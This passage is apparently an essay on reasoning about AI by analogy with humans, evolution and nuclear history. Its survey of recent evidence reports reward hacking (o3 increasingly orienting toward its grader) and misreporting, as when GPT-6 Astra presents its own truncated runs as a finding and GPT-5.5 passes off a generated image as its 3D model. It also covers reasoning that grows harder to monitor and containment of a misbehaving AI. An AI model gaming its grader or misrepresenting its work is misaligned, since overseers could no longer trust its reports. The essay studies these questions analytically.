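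A chatbot's lack of a continuous life matters most for predictions that rely on a stable character. Employers trust an employee of ten years because her past behavior helps them predict what she will do. But a chatbot's developer can change its character in an afternoon, sometimes without intending to.

| Human regularity | What mainly causes it in people | Should a model trained on human text share it? |
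|---|---|---|
| Giving way to an apparent expert | Social habits that people write about constantly | Probably, in conversation |
| Repeating only about seven digits | Limits of the brain's short-term memory | No, unless it is imitating someone |
| Keeping much the same character for years | Memory, relationships and a single life | No, a short training run can change it |
| Fighting to stay alive | An evolved drive | Perhaps, in situations that resemble stories about survival |

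Reinforcement learning could undermine the second premise of the argument. Neural networks that learned chess and Go from random weights, by reinforcement learning alone, play better than any human, and nobody would use human psychology to predict their moves. Language models start from human text instead, and Marks and colleagues think further training tends to reuse the characters already learned from that text because that is easier than building something new. But a reward can favour behaviour that no familiar character explains, and the growing sensitivity of OpenAI's o3 to its grader may be an example. As reinforcement learning makes up more of training, evidence from older models becomes a less reliable guide to newer ones.

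Some situations are also absent from human writing. No person has had to coordinate with thousands of exact copies of herself or lived knowing that her developer could rewrite her values. Marks and colleagues recommend writing new material about AI characters who handle these situations well, and they see Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to do this. Their advice implies that ordinary human examples would not be enough.

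### The shoggoth and its mask

Some people accept that chatbots behave like humans in conversation but think this is no evidence of what controls them. A popular cartoon shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a smiling human mask. On this view, the network has goals of its own, plays the Assistant for reasons people would not understand, and might stop in extreme circumstances.

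Marks and colleagues contrast this with what they call the operating system view, in which the network is like a computer running a simulation and the Assistant is a person inside it. On this view, the network has no more purpose of its own than the laws of physics do. They also describe positions in between, including one in which a simple mechanism switches between characters according to which one scores best. That mechanism could pursue a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping users talking.

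These views all predict a polite and helpful assistant in ordinary conversations, so such conversations cannot decide between them. Marks and colleagues therefore looked at what models write when they are not playing the Assistant. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a data file and continued the file, as a base model does. This suggests that no hidden agent is pursuing its own aims when the model is not playing the Assistant.

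Another test by Marks and colleagues was less reassuring. A user said a coin flip would decide between a harmless task that Claude likes and a harmful one that it strongly dislikes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's words. It made the coin land in favour of the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the harmful one 1 per cent of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's words as well as the Assistant's. One explanation is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes, and another is that the network itself now has preferences, but Marks and colleagues think the result does little to settle the question.

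Marks and colleagues' willingness to explain awkward results is also a weakness in their account. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that the equation was true, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a knowledgeable Assistant but lacked the skill to do it consistently. They may be right, but if every inhuman act counts as a bad performance of a human character, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. They also warn that researchers may find it easiest to interpret the parts of a network that come from human text. If so, the evidence from inside models makes them look more human than they are.

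Yudkowsky and Soares think that training gives AI systems strange drives that happened to score well, and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a world without value to people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that the first claim is plausible but less certain than they think. Language models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, and he thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape what the models want, although a model can understand honesty without caring about it. He also thinks pessimists treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

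Carlsmith's main reply is that safe motives may not need to be very human. If developers were building an AI to run the world according to its own values, those values would have to be almost exactly right, and strange ones would be disastrous. He thinks developers should instead build AI systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to deceive people or seize power. Such a system does not need to share our hopes for the future, and it can reject these opportunities for reasons no human would have, as long as it does so in every dangerous situation it actually meets.

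Carlsmith compares this with image recognition. Programs that classify pictures can fail on specially altered images that would fool no human, which suggests that they work quite differently from human vision. They are still reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike those in their training. But an image classifier does not usually face an opponent searching for a picture that will fool it, whereas a capable AI system with some aims of its own might search for a loophole in its refusal. He acknowledges this problem and adds that strange motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in a new situation.

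Carlsmith thinks human-likeness is useful mainly because it makes a system predictable. Predictability is also the best-supported part of the common-origin argument, but the support comes from situations that people have often written about, which don't include a chance to take power from all of humanity. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that a system with alien drives would turn down such a chance, but he considers relying on this extremely dangerous and wants developers to move quickly to a different arrangement.

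## Differences that disappear as AI systems change

A critic of an analogy between AI systems and human workers might point out that a chatbot forgets each conversation, or that developers can copy a model's weights exactly. Both differences are real, but the first describes the products of particular years and may be gone by 2040. The second will still hold then, because it applies to any system that runs on digital computers.

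Lasting differences mostly exist because a model is a file that developers can copy, pause and restore to an earlier version. Temporary differences come from how developers currently build models or how well those models perform.

Many analogies are about future AI systems, and a fault in present systems weakens those analogies only if it is likely to last. Suppose a listener is considering a comparison with human staff, and puts the carry-over probability at 0.1 if AI systems forget their work and 0.6 if they learn on the job. She thinks it 30 per cent likely that the systems of 2030 will still forget. Her carry-over probability for 2030 is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. If she is deciding whether to replace her bookkeeper with AI this year, the probability is much closer to 0.1.

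Calling a difference temporary is a forecast, so it needs evidence too. Some recent claims show how unevenly such differences disappear.

### Memory across sessions

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued that big companies had not transformed their work with language models mainly because the models did not learn on the job (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to do small tasks for his show, such as tidying transcripts, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. He compared leaving instructions for the next session to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes.

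Agents can now keep notes between sessions, so the claim that a model loses everything when a session ends is out of date. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits the notes with 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors, though a testimonial in a company's own publicity is weak evidence about other firms. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* argues that better notes will become a quite useful substitute for learning during 2026 and 2027.

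AI systems have also become good at learning within a session. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model into unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model beat the human efficiency baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

Patel's stricter standard was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel as well as a human editor would. Notes may not be enough to meet this standard, because the model's weights don't change and much of what an editor learns is hard to write down.

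### Long independent work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) provided evidence for critics who doubted that AI agents could complete long jobs alone. The paper used 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or 6 out of 240.

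| Date | Best result | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, amounts to about 99 projects. Some of the rise since the launch came from better working conditions for the agents. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the summer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 to $150. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. A firm could provide all of this, so the higher figure is the relevant one for judging what agents can do.

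The Center's results also suggest that length was the wrong way to describe the difficulty. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some jobs that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the projects. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that the index consists of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a high score would not show that AI can do a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with other people, which takes up a good part of many freelancers' week.

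### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, in which learning from raw data was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies the comparison to language models, with pre-training on internet text as the bulk of the cake. If someone compared chatbots with game-playing programs that exploit bugs to raise their scores, a critic could reply that chatbots mostly learn by imitating people.

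That reply was strong when applied to the chatbots of 2022. Since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, using automatic checks to score answers to mathematical and programming problems. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described laboratories trying to build a whole range of skills into their models before release. He argued that this approach would be doomed if the laboratories were close to a system that learned as people do. On his view, developers rely on reinforcement learning partly because models still can't learn on the job.

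Companies seldom publish how much of their computing power goes into reinforcement learning. That share matters less than whether rewards have moved a model's behaviour away from what we would expect from human text. OpenAI's o3 focused increasingly on its grader, which suggests that rewards can do this. The old reply still works fairly well for predictions about ordinary conversation, but badly for long tasks that a machine scores.

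### Readable reasoning

Reasoning models also brought a reassuring difference between AI systems and human employees. A dishonest employee can keep her plans in her head, but these models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and an overseer can read it. In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities jointly welcomed this as a way to catch misconduct and warned that it might not last.

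The warning that models might stop reasoning in readable English was sensible. Rewarding a model for correct answers gives it no particular reason to keep its working in plain English, which may not be the best medium for every problem. Developers could also build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, or teach models to hide talk of cheating by penalising it. Models still produce readable reasoning in late 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that they are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that overseers can rely on that reasoning less than they could a year earlier.

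### Dependence on human help

Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes an October 2025 interview in which Karpathy, an AI researcher, said that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern they would hire. Karpathy said that nobody was yet giving agents such work because they plainly could not do it.

A year later, the answer depends on the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements, and a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs gave no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was studying. However, Hong and colleagues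 had to remove a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

AI has gone further in programming. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. heeki writes in *Moving faster than policy* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its own codebase. That figure doesn't measure how often a person chose the task or corrected the result. But the general claim that "AI needs human help" will probably be wrong about some tasks and right about others for years.

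### Did reasoning models restore the evolution comparison?

Pope argued that developers would repeat the sudden human leap only if they built a learner inside the AI system, gave it billions of times more optimising power than the training process outside it, and left it unsupervised, and that nobody seemed likely to do this. A reader of his essay later asked whether very long chains of reasoning come close to these conditions. A reasoning model may spend thousands of steps on one problem, trying methods and dropping those that fail. Training then adjusts its weights, often based only on whether the final answer was right. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, by Ku, Griffiths and Chan, draws a similar parallel, comparing learning in the weights to genetic evolution, and learning from the text in front of the model to an animal's adaptation within its lifetime.

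The resemblance is real, but several differences remain. A model starts each problem with everything it learned in pre-training, including a good idea of what people want. Developers can score a model's reasoning as well as its answer, whereas natural selection could not act on what an animal had seen or thought. Most importantly, training updates the model's weights to keep some of what worked.

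The amounts of learning also still differ greatly. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain makes 1.2 billion updates between rounds of selection. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents shared the Navier–Stokes work equally, each wrote about 13 million tokens. Counting each token as one update, which is crude, that is about one ninetieth of the brain's total. Ordinary training episodes are much shorter.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* suggests the term "slack" for how much an inner learning process can do before the outer one corrects it. Evolution allowed a lifetime of slack. A model that people correct after every short answer has very little, and a model that works for days before anyone scores the result has more. The post suggests measuring slack by the number of unsupervised steps between rewards. If researchers managed this, the two sides could argue about how much slack AI training allows instead of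 whether training is "like" evolution.

A listener who accepted Pope's argument, and so put her carry-over probability for a sharp left turn at 0.05, might now raise it to 0.15. If she puts the chance of a sharp left turn at 0.8 when the human mechanism operates and 0.2 when it doesn't, her overall estimate of that chance rises from 0.23 to 0.29. Agents that kept learning for months after training, with nobody checking what they learned, would justify a larger increase.

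### Reassuring similarities can lapse too

Removing one difference can create another. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel points out that models able to learn on the job could pool what all their copies learn, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. AI would then gain experience more as human staff do, but that experience would spread faster than it does among people.

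Similarities that reassure people can also disappear. A pharmacist sells the same compound that doctors tested in trials, and a company that releases a model can likewise offer the same weights that its testers examined. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models may start learning in their weights after release sooner than people assume, and that this would have serious implications for safety research that assumes frozen weights. A model that kept changing would gradually become one its testers had never examined, and the comparison with approved medicines would no longer be reassuring.

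If a model kept learning while in use, two copies that had spent a year in different offices would no longer be alike. That would weaken the argument that all copies will share the same fault. Developers could still duplicate the weights, so the ability to copy would remain a difference between AI systems and people.

### How to state a temporary difference

A critic can make a temporary difference much more useful by stating what the difference is, which system and date it describes, which conclusion it blocks, and what observation would show that it no longer holds.

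| Claim | System and date | Conclusion it blocks | Observation that would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not learn a job by doing it | Chatbots, June 2025 | AI staff will gain expertise with experience, as people do | After six months, an AI editor knows a client's preferences as well as a human editor would |
| It fails most freelance projects | Best agent on the Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | Clients can use agents for most of the work they now give to freelancers | Human judges accept more than half of its projects |
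| It mainly imitates people | Chatbots, 2022 | It will exploit its scoring, as game-playing programs do | Reward training makes a model side with its grader against users |
| People can read its plans | Reasoning models, 2025 | It can prepare misconduct unseen, as an embezzler can | Models regularly misbehave while their written reasoning looks innocent |

The observation in the third row has already occurred, at least in the o3 training run that researchers studied. The observation in the second row has not, because the best score is 41.3 per cent. If the critic had set the threshold at 10 per cent, her claim would have stopped being true in the summer of 2026. The threshold should depend on the conclusion she is disputing, and 10 per cent would be better if that conclusion is only that agents will take some work from freelancers.

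A critic who says what result would make her withdraw an objection should also say who will judge that result. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, and it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 presented a picture from an image generator as a view of its own 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D model. If the critic had set her threshold at 10 per cent and trusted the automated judge, she would have withdrawn her objection too early.

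### Can future systems rescue any argument?

A sceptic may object that treating differences as temporary makes analogies about AI impossible to refute, because whenever present systems don't behave as the analogy suggests, its defender can answer that later ones will. The objection is fair if the defender says nothing more, much as it is fair to object that "AI is different" fits any outcome.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that white-collar work would be automated within about five years even if AI progress stalled completely. Patel replied in his essay that if progress stopped at that point, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. Because progress continued, events cannot refute either forecast.

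Bricken and his colleague Sholto Douglas also expected that by the end of 2026 a person would be able to tell an agent to do her taxes, and it would find the receipts, chase missing invoices, ask her about doubtful items and submit the form. Patel bet against this and gave even odds for 2028. Anyone can test the forecast by giving an agent a year's paperwork.

A single forecast at even odds proves little about the forecaster's judgment, whether or not it comes true. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032, and a commenter who had worked on the AI 2027 scenario gave even odds for the end of 2028. If AI reaches that level in 2030, neither forecast will have been clearly wrong. But a forecaster who gives many such dates builds a record that others can check.

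A stated trigger commits the defender of an analogy in two ways. If AI systems start to learn on the job and still don't behave as her comparison with human staff predicted, she can no longer blame the missing memory. If the date she gave passes and they still forget, she has to admit that the difference may last longer than she thought. The listener who had put the chance of the difference lasting at 30 per cent might then raise it to 60, which would lower the listener's carry-over probability from 0.45 to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30.

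## Combining several imperfect analogies

Someone who compares AI systems with human staff and then finds a critical difference seldom gives up her conclusion. She usually has other comparisons, perhaps with animal breeding or nuclear weapons, though critics have found a flaw in each of those too. Several flawed analogies can sometimes support a conclusion that none of them supports alone, depending mostly on whether they have the same flaw.

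Several imperfect analogies support a conclusion more strongly when they don't share the same flaws. Before anyone gave meperidine to people, researchers tried it on rats, rabbits and dogs. All three differ from humans, but a quirk of the rat's liver that makes a drug look safe is less likely to turn up in a dog than in another strain of rat. Agreement among three strains of laboratory rat would therefore have meant much less.

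The usual form of an argument by analogy has only one source case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this form leaves out reasoning from several source cases at once, which lawyers often do.

### Why a second source should help

Philosophers disagree about why adding a source strengthens an argument by analogy, and some have denied that it does. Deductivists treat an argument by analogy as a demand for consistency. For example, someone might accept that not everyone has an equal right to play in a university's hockey team, because places should go to people who have trained an aptitude. The same principle covers admission to the university, so to be consistent they must also accept that not everyone has an equal right to study there. On this view, the principle alone supports the conclusion. Adding the university orchestra as a second source would make the conclusion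 harder to refute, because a critic would have two arguments to answer, but the conclusion would be only as acceptable as the better argument made it.

Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, rejects this rule because people do not judge analogies that way. He prefers to treat each source as a piece of evidence, and he illustrates this with a coin. If it lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and then 50 times in the next 100, your estimate of the chance of heads stays at one half, but you trust the estimate more. If a third 100 tosses produce 80 heads, the estimate rises to 180 out of 300, or 0.6. Evidence can therefore change both a conclusion's probability and your confidence in that probability, whereas he thinks a second deductive argument can usually change only the confidence.

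Botting also acknowledges an objection to this. People often classify a second case as they do only because it resembles the first, and then counting both means counting the first twice. If invented cases count, a speaker could make her argument as strong as she liked by inventing more of them. He answers that two sources may have the feature of interest for different reasons, in which case a target resembling both is more likely to have it. Even this can fail, because a feature the target shares with one source may count against the conclusion in the other.

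Juthe (2019), in *A Defense of Analogy Inference as Sui generis*, agrees that more sources strengthen an argument but denies that they do so in the way that more coin tosses do. One of his reasons is that two things have only so many relevant similarities. Richard Taylor argued that memory, like perception, needs no independent justification, since both make us aware of things immediately and both tell us about things at a distance, in time or in space. Once Taylor has listed the features that matter to justification, adding that memory and perception are both functions of the brain is pointless. By contrast, Juthe says, every further white swan adds some support to the claim that swans are white. He also points out that some similarities matter more than others, while every swan counts the same. Finally, he says that a relevant difference can undercut an analogy, while a black swan contradicts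 the general claim without cancelling the support the white ones gave.

His point about similarities is right, and it is another reason not to count rows in Hesse's table. But it concerns adding similarities to one comparison, so it leaves open what a new source contributes. A hundred white swans from one lake are weaker evidence that swans in general are white than ten from ten countries, because the hundred may all be white for a local reason. Similarly, whatever kind of inference analogies turn out to be, a new source helps to the extent that it could have supported a different conclusion even though the earlier ones agreed.

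### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a listener puts the odds of some conclusion about AI at 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20 per cent. She then hears three analogies, each of which favours the conclusion by 2 to 1. This means that a source of that kind would point to the conclusion twice as often if it were true as if it were false. If the analogies are independent, so that their errors have nothing to do with one another, she can multiply:

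1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2

Her odds are now 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. One analogy would have brought her only to 33 per cent. So three weak analogies can together make a conclusion probable when none of them could alone.

Now suppose that all three rest on the same assumption, which she thinks has a probability of 0.5. If the assumption holds, each analogy points to the conclusion with probability 0.8 if the conclusion is true and 0.4 if it is false, which is 2 to 1 as before. If the assumption fails, each points to the conclusion with probability 0.6 either way, and so tells her nothing. The probability that all three point to the conclusion is then:

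- if the conclusion is true, 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.364
- if the conclusion is false, 0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.140

The joint ratio is 0.364 / 0.140 = 2.6, not 8. Multiplying it by her prior odds gives odds of 0.65, or a probability of 39 per cent.

Most of that drop comes from her doubt about the assumption, and little from the analogies sharing it. If each analogy had rested on a separate assumption, also with a probability of 0.5, each would have favoured the conclusion by 1.4 to 1, and together they would have brought her to 41 per cent. The sharing matters much more when somebody finds out whether an assumption is true.

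| What the listener learns | All three share one assumption | Each has its own assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 39% | 41% |
| One assumption fails | 20% | 33% |
| One assumption holds | 67% | 49% |

If the shared assumption fails, she is back at 20 per cent, where she was before she heard any of the analogies. When the assumptions are separate, the other two analogies still count if the first one fails.

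In debates about AI, comparisons with people are the most common example of analogies that share a weakness. Someone might argue that a company could contain an AI system that misbehaved, because banks survive embezzlers, police forces survive corrupt officers and intelligence agencies survive spies. All three rely partly on the wrongdoer's colleagues being different people, so all three analogies are weaker if the AI system works alongside copies of itself. Adding hospitals that survive a negligent surgeon would hardly help, because a surgeon's colleagues are also different people.

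A better fourth source would not depend on human variety. In the 1840s many Irish farmers grew a single variety of potato from tubers, so their plants were almost genetically identical, and blight destroyed the crop across the country. This comparison is also flawed, because developers can correct a model after its first failure, which the farmers could not do with their crop. But its flaws differ from those of the other comparisons and it supports the opposite conclusion, so listeners can learn something from it that they would not learn from a fourth group of human colleagues.

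A conclusion can also be harder to reject when the analogies supporting it have different flaws. Critics of the comparison between evolution and AI training say that humans acquired rough drives because the genome was so small. That does not explain why pupils learn to cheat when a school rewards marks, because those rewards act directly on the brain. The comparison with pupils is weak for a different reason, because children have inborn drives that a new network lacks. To reject the mild conclusion that rewarding results need not instil the aim behind them, a critic needs one explanation for humanity's drives and another for the pupils' cheating, and it is less likely that both are right than that either one is.

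### Tests of the method

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), Green and Armstrong tested whether people forecast better when they use past cases systematically. They asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. In one, artists had occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. In another, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. For each conflict, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes.

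Some experts used only their judgement. Others had to list similar conflicts, describe the similarities and differences, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and say which of the outcomes it matched. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the case that each expert rated most similar as that expert's forecast. They also asked the experts for their own forecasts, but only to compare them with the ones derived from the ratings.

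| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% |
| Expert recalled one analogy | 38% |
| Expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The procedure beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. It also beat the experts' own forecasts, which were right 42 per cent of the time even after the experts had listed their analogies. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted their own analogies, the forecast was right 25 per cent of the time, and the procedure would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues made no difference to accuracy, and experts with longer careers in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

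These results are encouraging, but the study was small, and the 60 per cent figure comes from 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to the methods at random. They also counted as unaided the experts who tried the procedure but could think of no similar case. That choice probably had little effect, since those experts were right about a third of the time, much like the rest of the unaided group.

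Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies instead of using only the closest, including a simple vote and votes weighted by similarity, and accuracy fell to 39 or 40 per cent. This seems to support the rule that Botting rejects, by which a conclusion is as strong as the closest analogy makes it. However, experts who recalled several cases did much better than experts who recalled one, even though the forecasts used only one case from each. A longer list may be more likely to include a very close case, or people who can remember several similar conflicts may also understand conflicts better. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, but neither requires the extra cases to add evidence of their own.

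Other research supports using more cases. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team on a new school curriculum. The members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, who had seen many such projects, how similar teams had fared. This member recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

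Kahneman's question is an example of what forecasters call the outside view, which means setting aside a project's details and looking at how similar projects turned out. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested this approach on private-equity investment decisions and found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In a second test, on film revenues, they combined reference classes with reasoning from particular cases, and this produced better forecasts than regression models did.

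McKinsey Quarterly describes an experiment in which a group at a private-equity company planned an investment step by step and expected a median return of about 50 per cent. The group then filled in a table comparing it with categories of similar investments. A McKinsey graphic on the outside view shows an estimated return falling from 50 to 20 per cent. A lower forecast isn't necessarily more accurate, so Lovallo and colleagues' comparison is the better evidence.

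The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An investor can find many past deals that differ from hers, and the average of their returns is a sensible forecast because their peculiarities partly cancel out. An expert on strikes who adds his third-best example to his best one dilutes a good comparison with a poorer one. People who argue about AI are usually in the expert's position. They have a handful of sources, often from different fields, so looking hard for the closest source on a given question is likely to help more than going with what most of them suggest. Their sources are also less similar to the case in question than those in either study, since a pay dispute resembles other pay disputes far more than AI training resembles dog breeding.

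### Reference class tennis

In a debate about whether AI is dangerous, one person may put it in the class of new technologies that frightened people, most of which turned out to be fairly safe. Her opponent may put it in the class of more capable newcomers, and point out that other human species died out after ours spread. She may then cite electricity, and he may cite nuclear weapons. Forecasters call this reference class tennis. Each person chooses a class after seeing which conclusion it supports, so the cases reflect what that person already believed.

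A single analogy chosen this way can seriously mislead. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied only on the example of Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

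A systematic procedure doesn't always prevent this, as Green and Armstrong's later work suggests. They collected analogies to what they called the alarm over global warming by searching the literature and asking experts with different views to nominate cases. They screened the nominations against stated criteria, coded each case, and planned to derive the forecast by a fixed rule. They ended up with 26 past alarms.

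In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the plan but found the results disturbing. He knew two of the cases well, electrical wiring and household radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Both threatened a limited number of people, unlike a global rise in temperature. For radon, Green and Armstrong had coded the original forecast of harm as wrong in direction, which would mean that breathing radon prevents cancer. Gelman thought this a minority view at best. A commenter noticed that Green and Armstrong had coded none of the 26 forecasts as accurate.

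The word "alarm" may be part of the problem, because people tend to remember a warning as an alarm if it proved false and as a discovery if it proved true. Someone who searches for past alarms will therefore find mostly false ones, even if she follows the remaining steps carefully.

Several precautions make it harder to pick cases that favor a preferred answer. The simplest is to write down the question and the conditions for including a case, and to collect the cases, before looking at how any of them turned out. People on both sides should nominate cases, and somebody who doesn't know which answer helps which side should code them. These precautions help less with famous cases like the Industrial Revolution, because everybody already knows how they turned out. The best protection there is a condition strict enough to force obscure cases onto the list along with the famous ones. If two reasonable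 reference classes still give very different answers, the forecaster should report both.

It also helps to score each source separately for each question, because a source can be useful for one question and useless for another. The scores below are rough judgements, and readers may dispute any of them.

| Source | Can rival states check one another's compliance with an AI treaty? | Will training instil unintended aims? | Can an organisation contain a system that misbehaves? |
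|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fair: both need scarce equipment, but software is easier to hide | None: a warhead has no aims | Weak: a warhead does not act by itself |
| Natural selection | None | Fair for "may", weaker for "probably" | None |
| School pupils | None | Fair: teachers set the rewards, but children bring their own drives | Weak: pupils differ from one another |
| Human staff | Weak: inspectors can interview people, but states control whom they meet | Weak: staff have lives and interests outside work | Weak: copies can all fail together |

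A player who scores her sources this way can still cheat, but she can't win a point about treaties with an example that only supports a point about training. The table also shows which questions have no good source. On containment, every entry is weak or empty, and most of the weak ones are comparisons with people, so agreement among them would add little support.

### Different lessons from nuclear history

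Work on governing AI shows how one historical case can answer several questions with varying success. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is useful throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that no event has united governments over its dangers the way the bombing of Hiroshima did.

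Hatz argues that these differences matter less than critics think, because many writers use the comparison in ways that do not need close similarity. They use it to find concepts for describing rivalry, to learn what failed, and to make bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments have seriously considered such proposals before.

She is clearly right about the last of these. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. This refutes the claim that no great power would ever consider such control, whatever the differences between uranium and software. Analogies can also supply useful concepts, but concepts are not evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. They suggest that rival states could deter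 one another from racing to build a superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it would need. The idea comes from the Cold War, but that history can't show whether a state would notice a rival's AI project in time to act.

Warnings need more similarity than Hatz allows, because "this failed before, so it will fail again" is an ordinary argument by analogy. It assumes that the same mechanism will operate again, and a difference between the cases can prevent that. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that developers should not leave safety work until just before they build very powerful AI, since rivals would be close behind and there would be little time. The main difference between the cases strengthens his argument, because a thief can carry a model's weights on a hard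 drive. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to react similarly to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Such suspicion does not depend on whether the technology is a bomb or a program, so the usual differences between nuclear weapons and AI do not weaken this warning.

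The same list seriously weakens proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency's inspectors track physical material, and several of the works Hatz reviews stress that software would be much harder to track. Baker, one of the more hopeful writers, thinks inspectors could manage by concentrating on chips.

Many proposals also borrow from other fields, such as incident reporting from aviation and shared research from the European physics laboratory CERN. Because these analogies answer different questions, they don't strengthen one another, but a flaw in one doesn't weaken the others. For example, if pilots report near misses for reasons that don't apply to AI companies, Ord's warning about spies is unaffected.

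Forty-three works on nuclear history amount to far fewer than 43 independent sources, because they study one technology over a few decades. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote about the Baruch Plan, acknowledge that it is hard to learn from a single case. The works also draw different lessons from the same events. For example, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. Grace finds that his success was limited or ambiguous at best, while Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can itself do harm by damaging trust and deliberation.

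Several of the proposals also assume that advanced chips are the equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce input that governments can track and withhold. Sastry and colleagues, who developed this idea in detail, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them without the chips that trained them, whereas uranium can't be duplicated. The number of proposals that rely on controlling hardware matters less than how likely that control is to work, because if it failed, most of them would fail together.

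## The objection that AI is too new for any precedent

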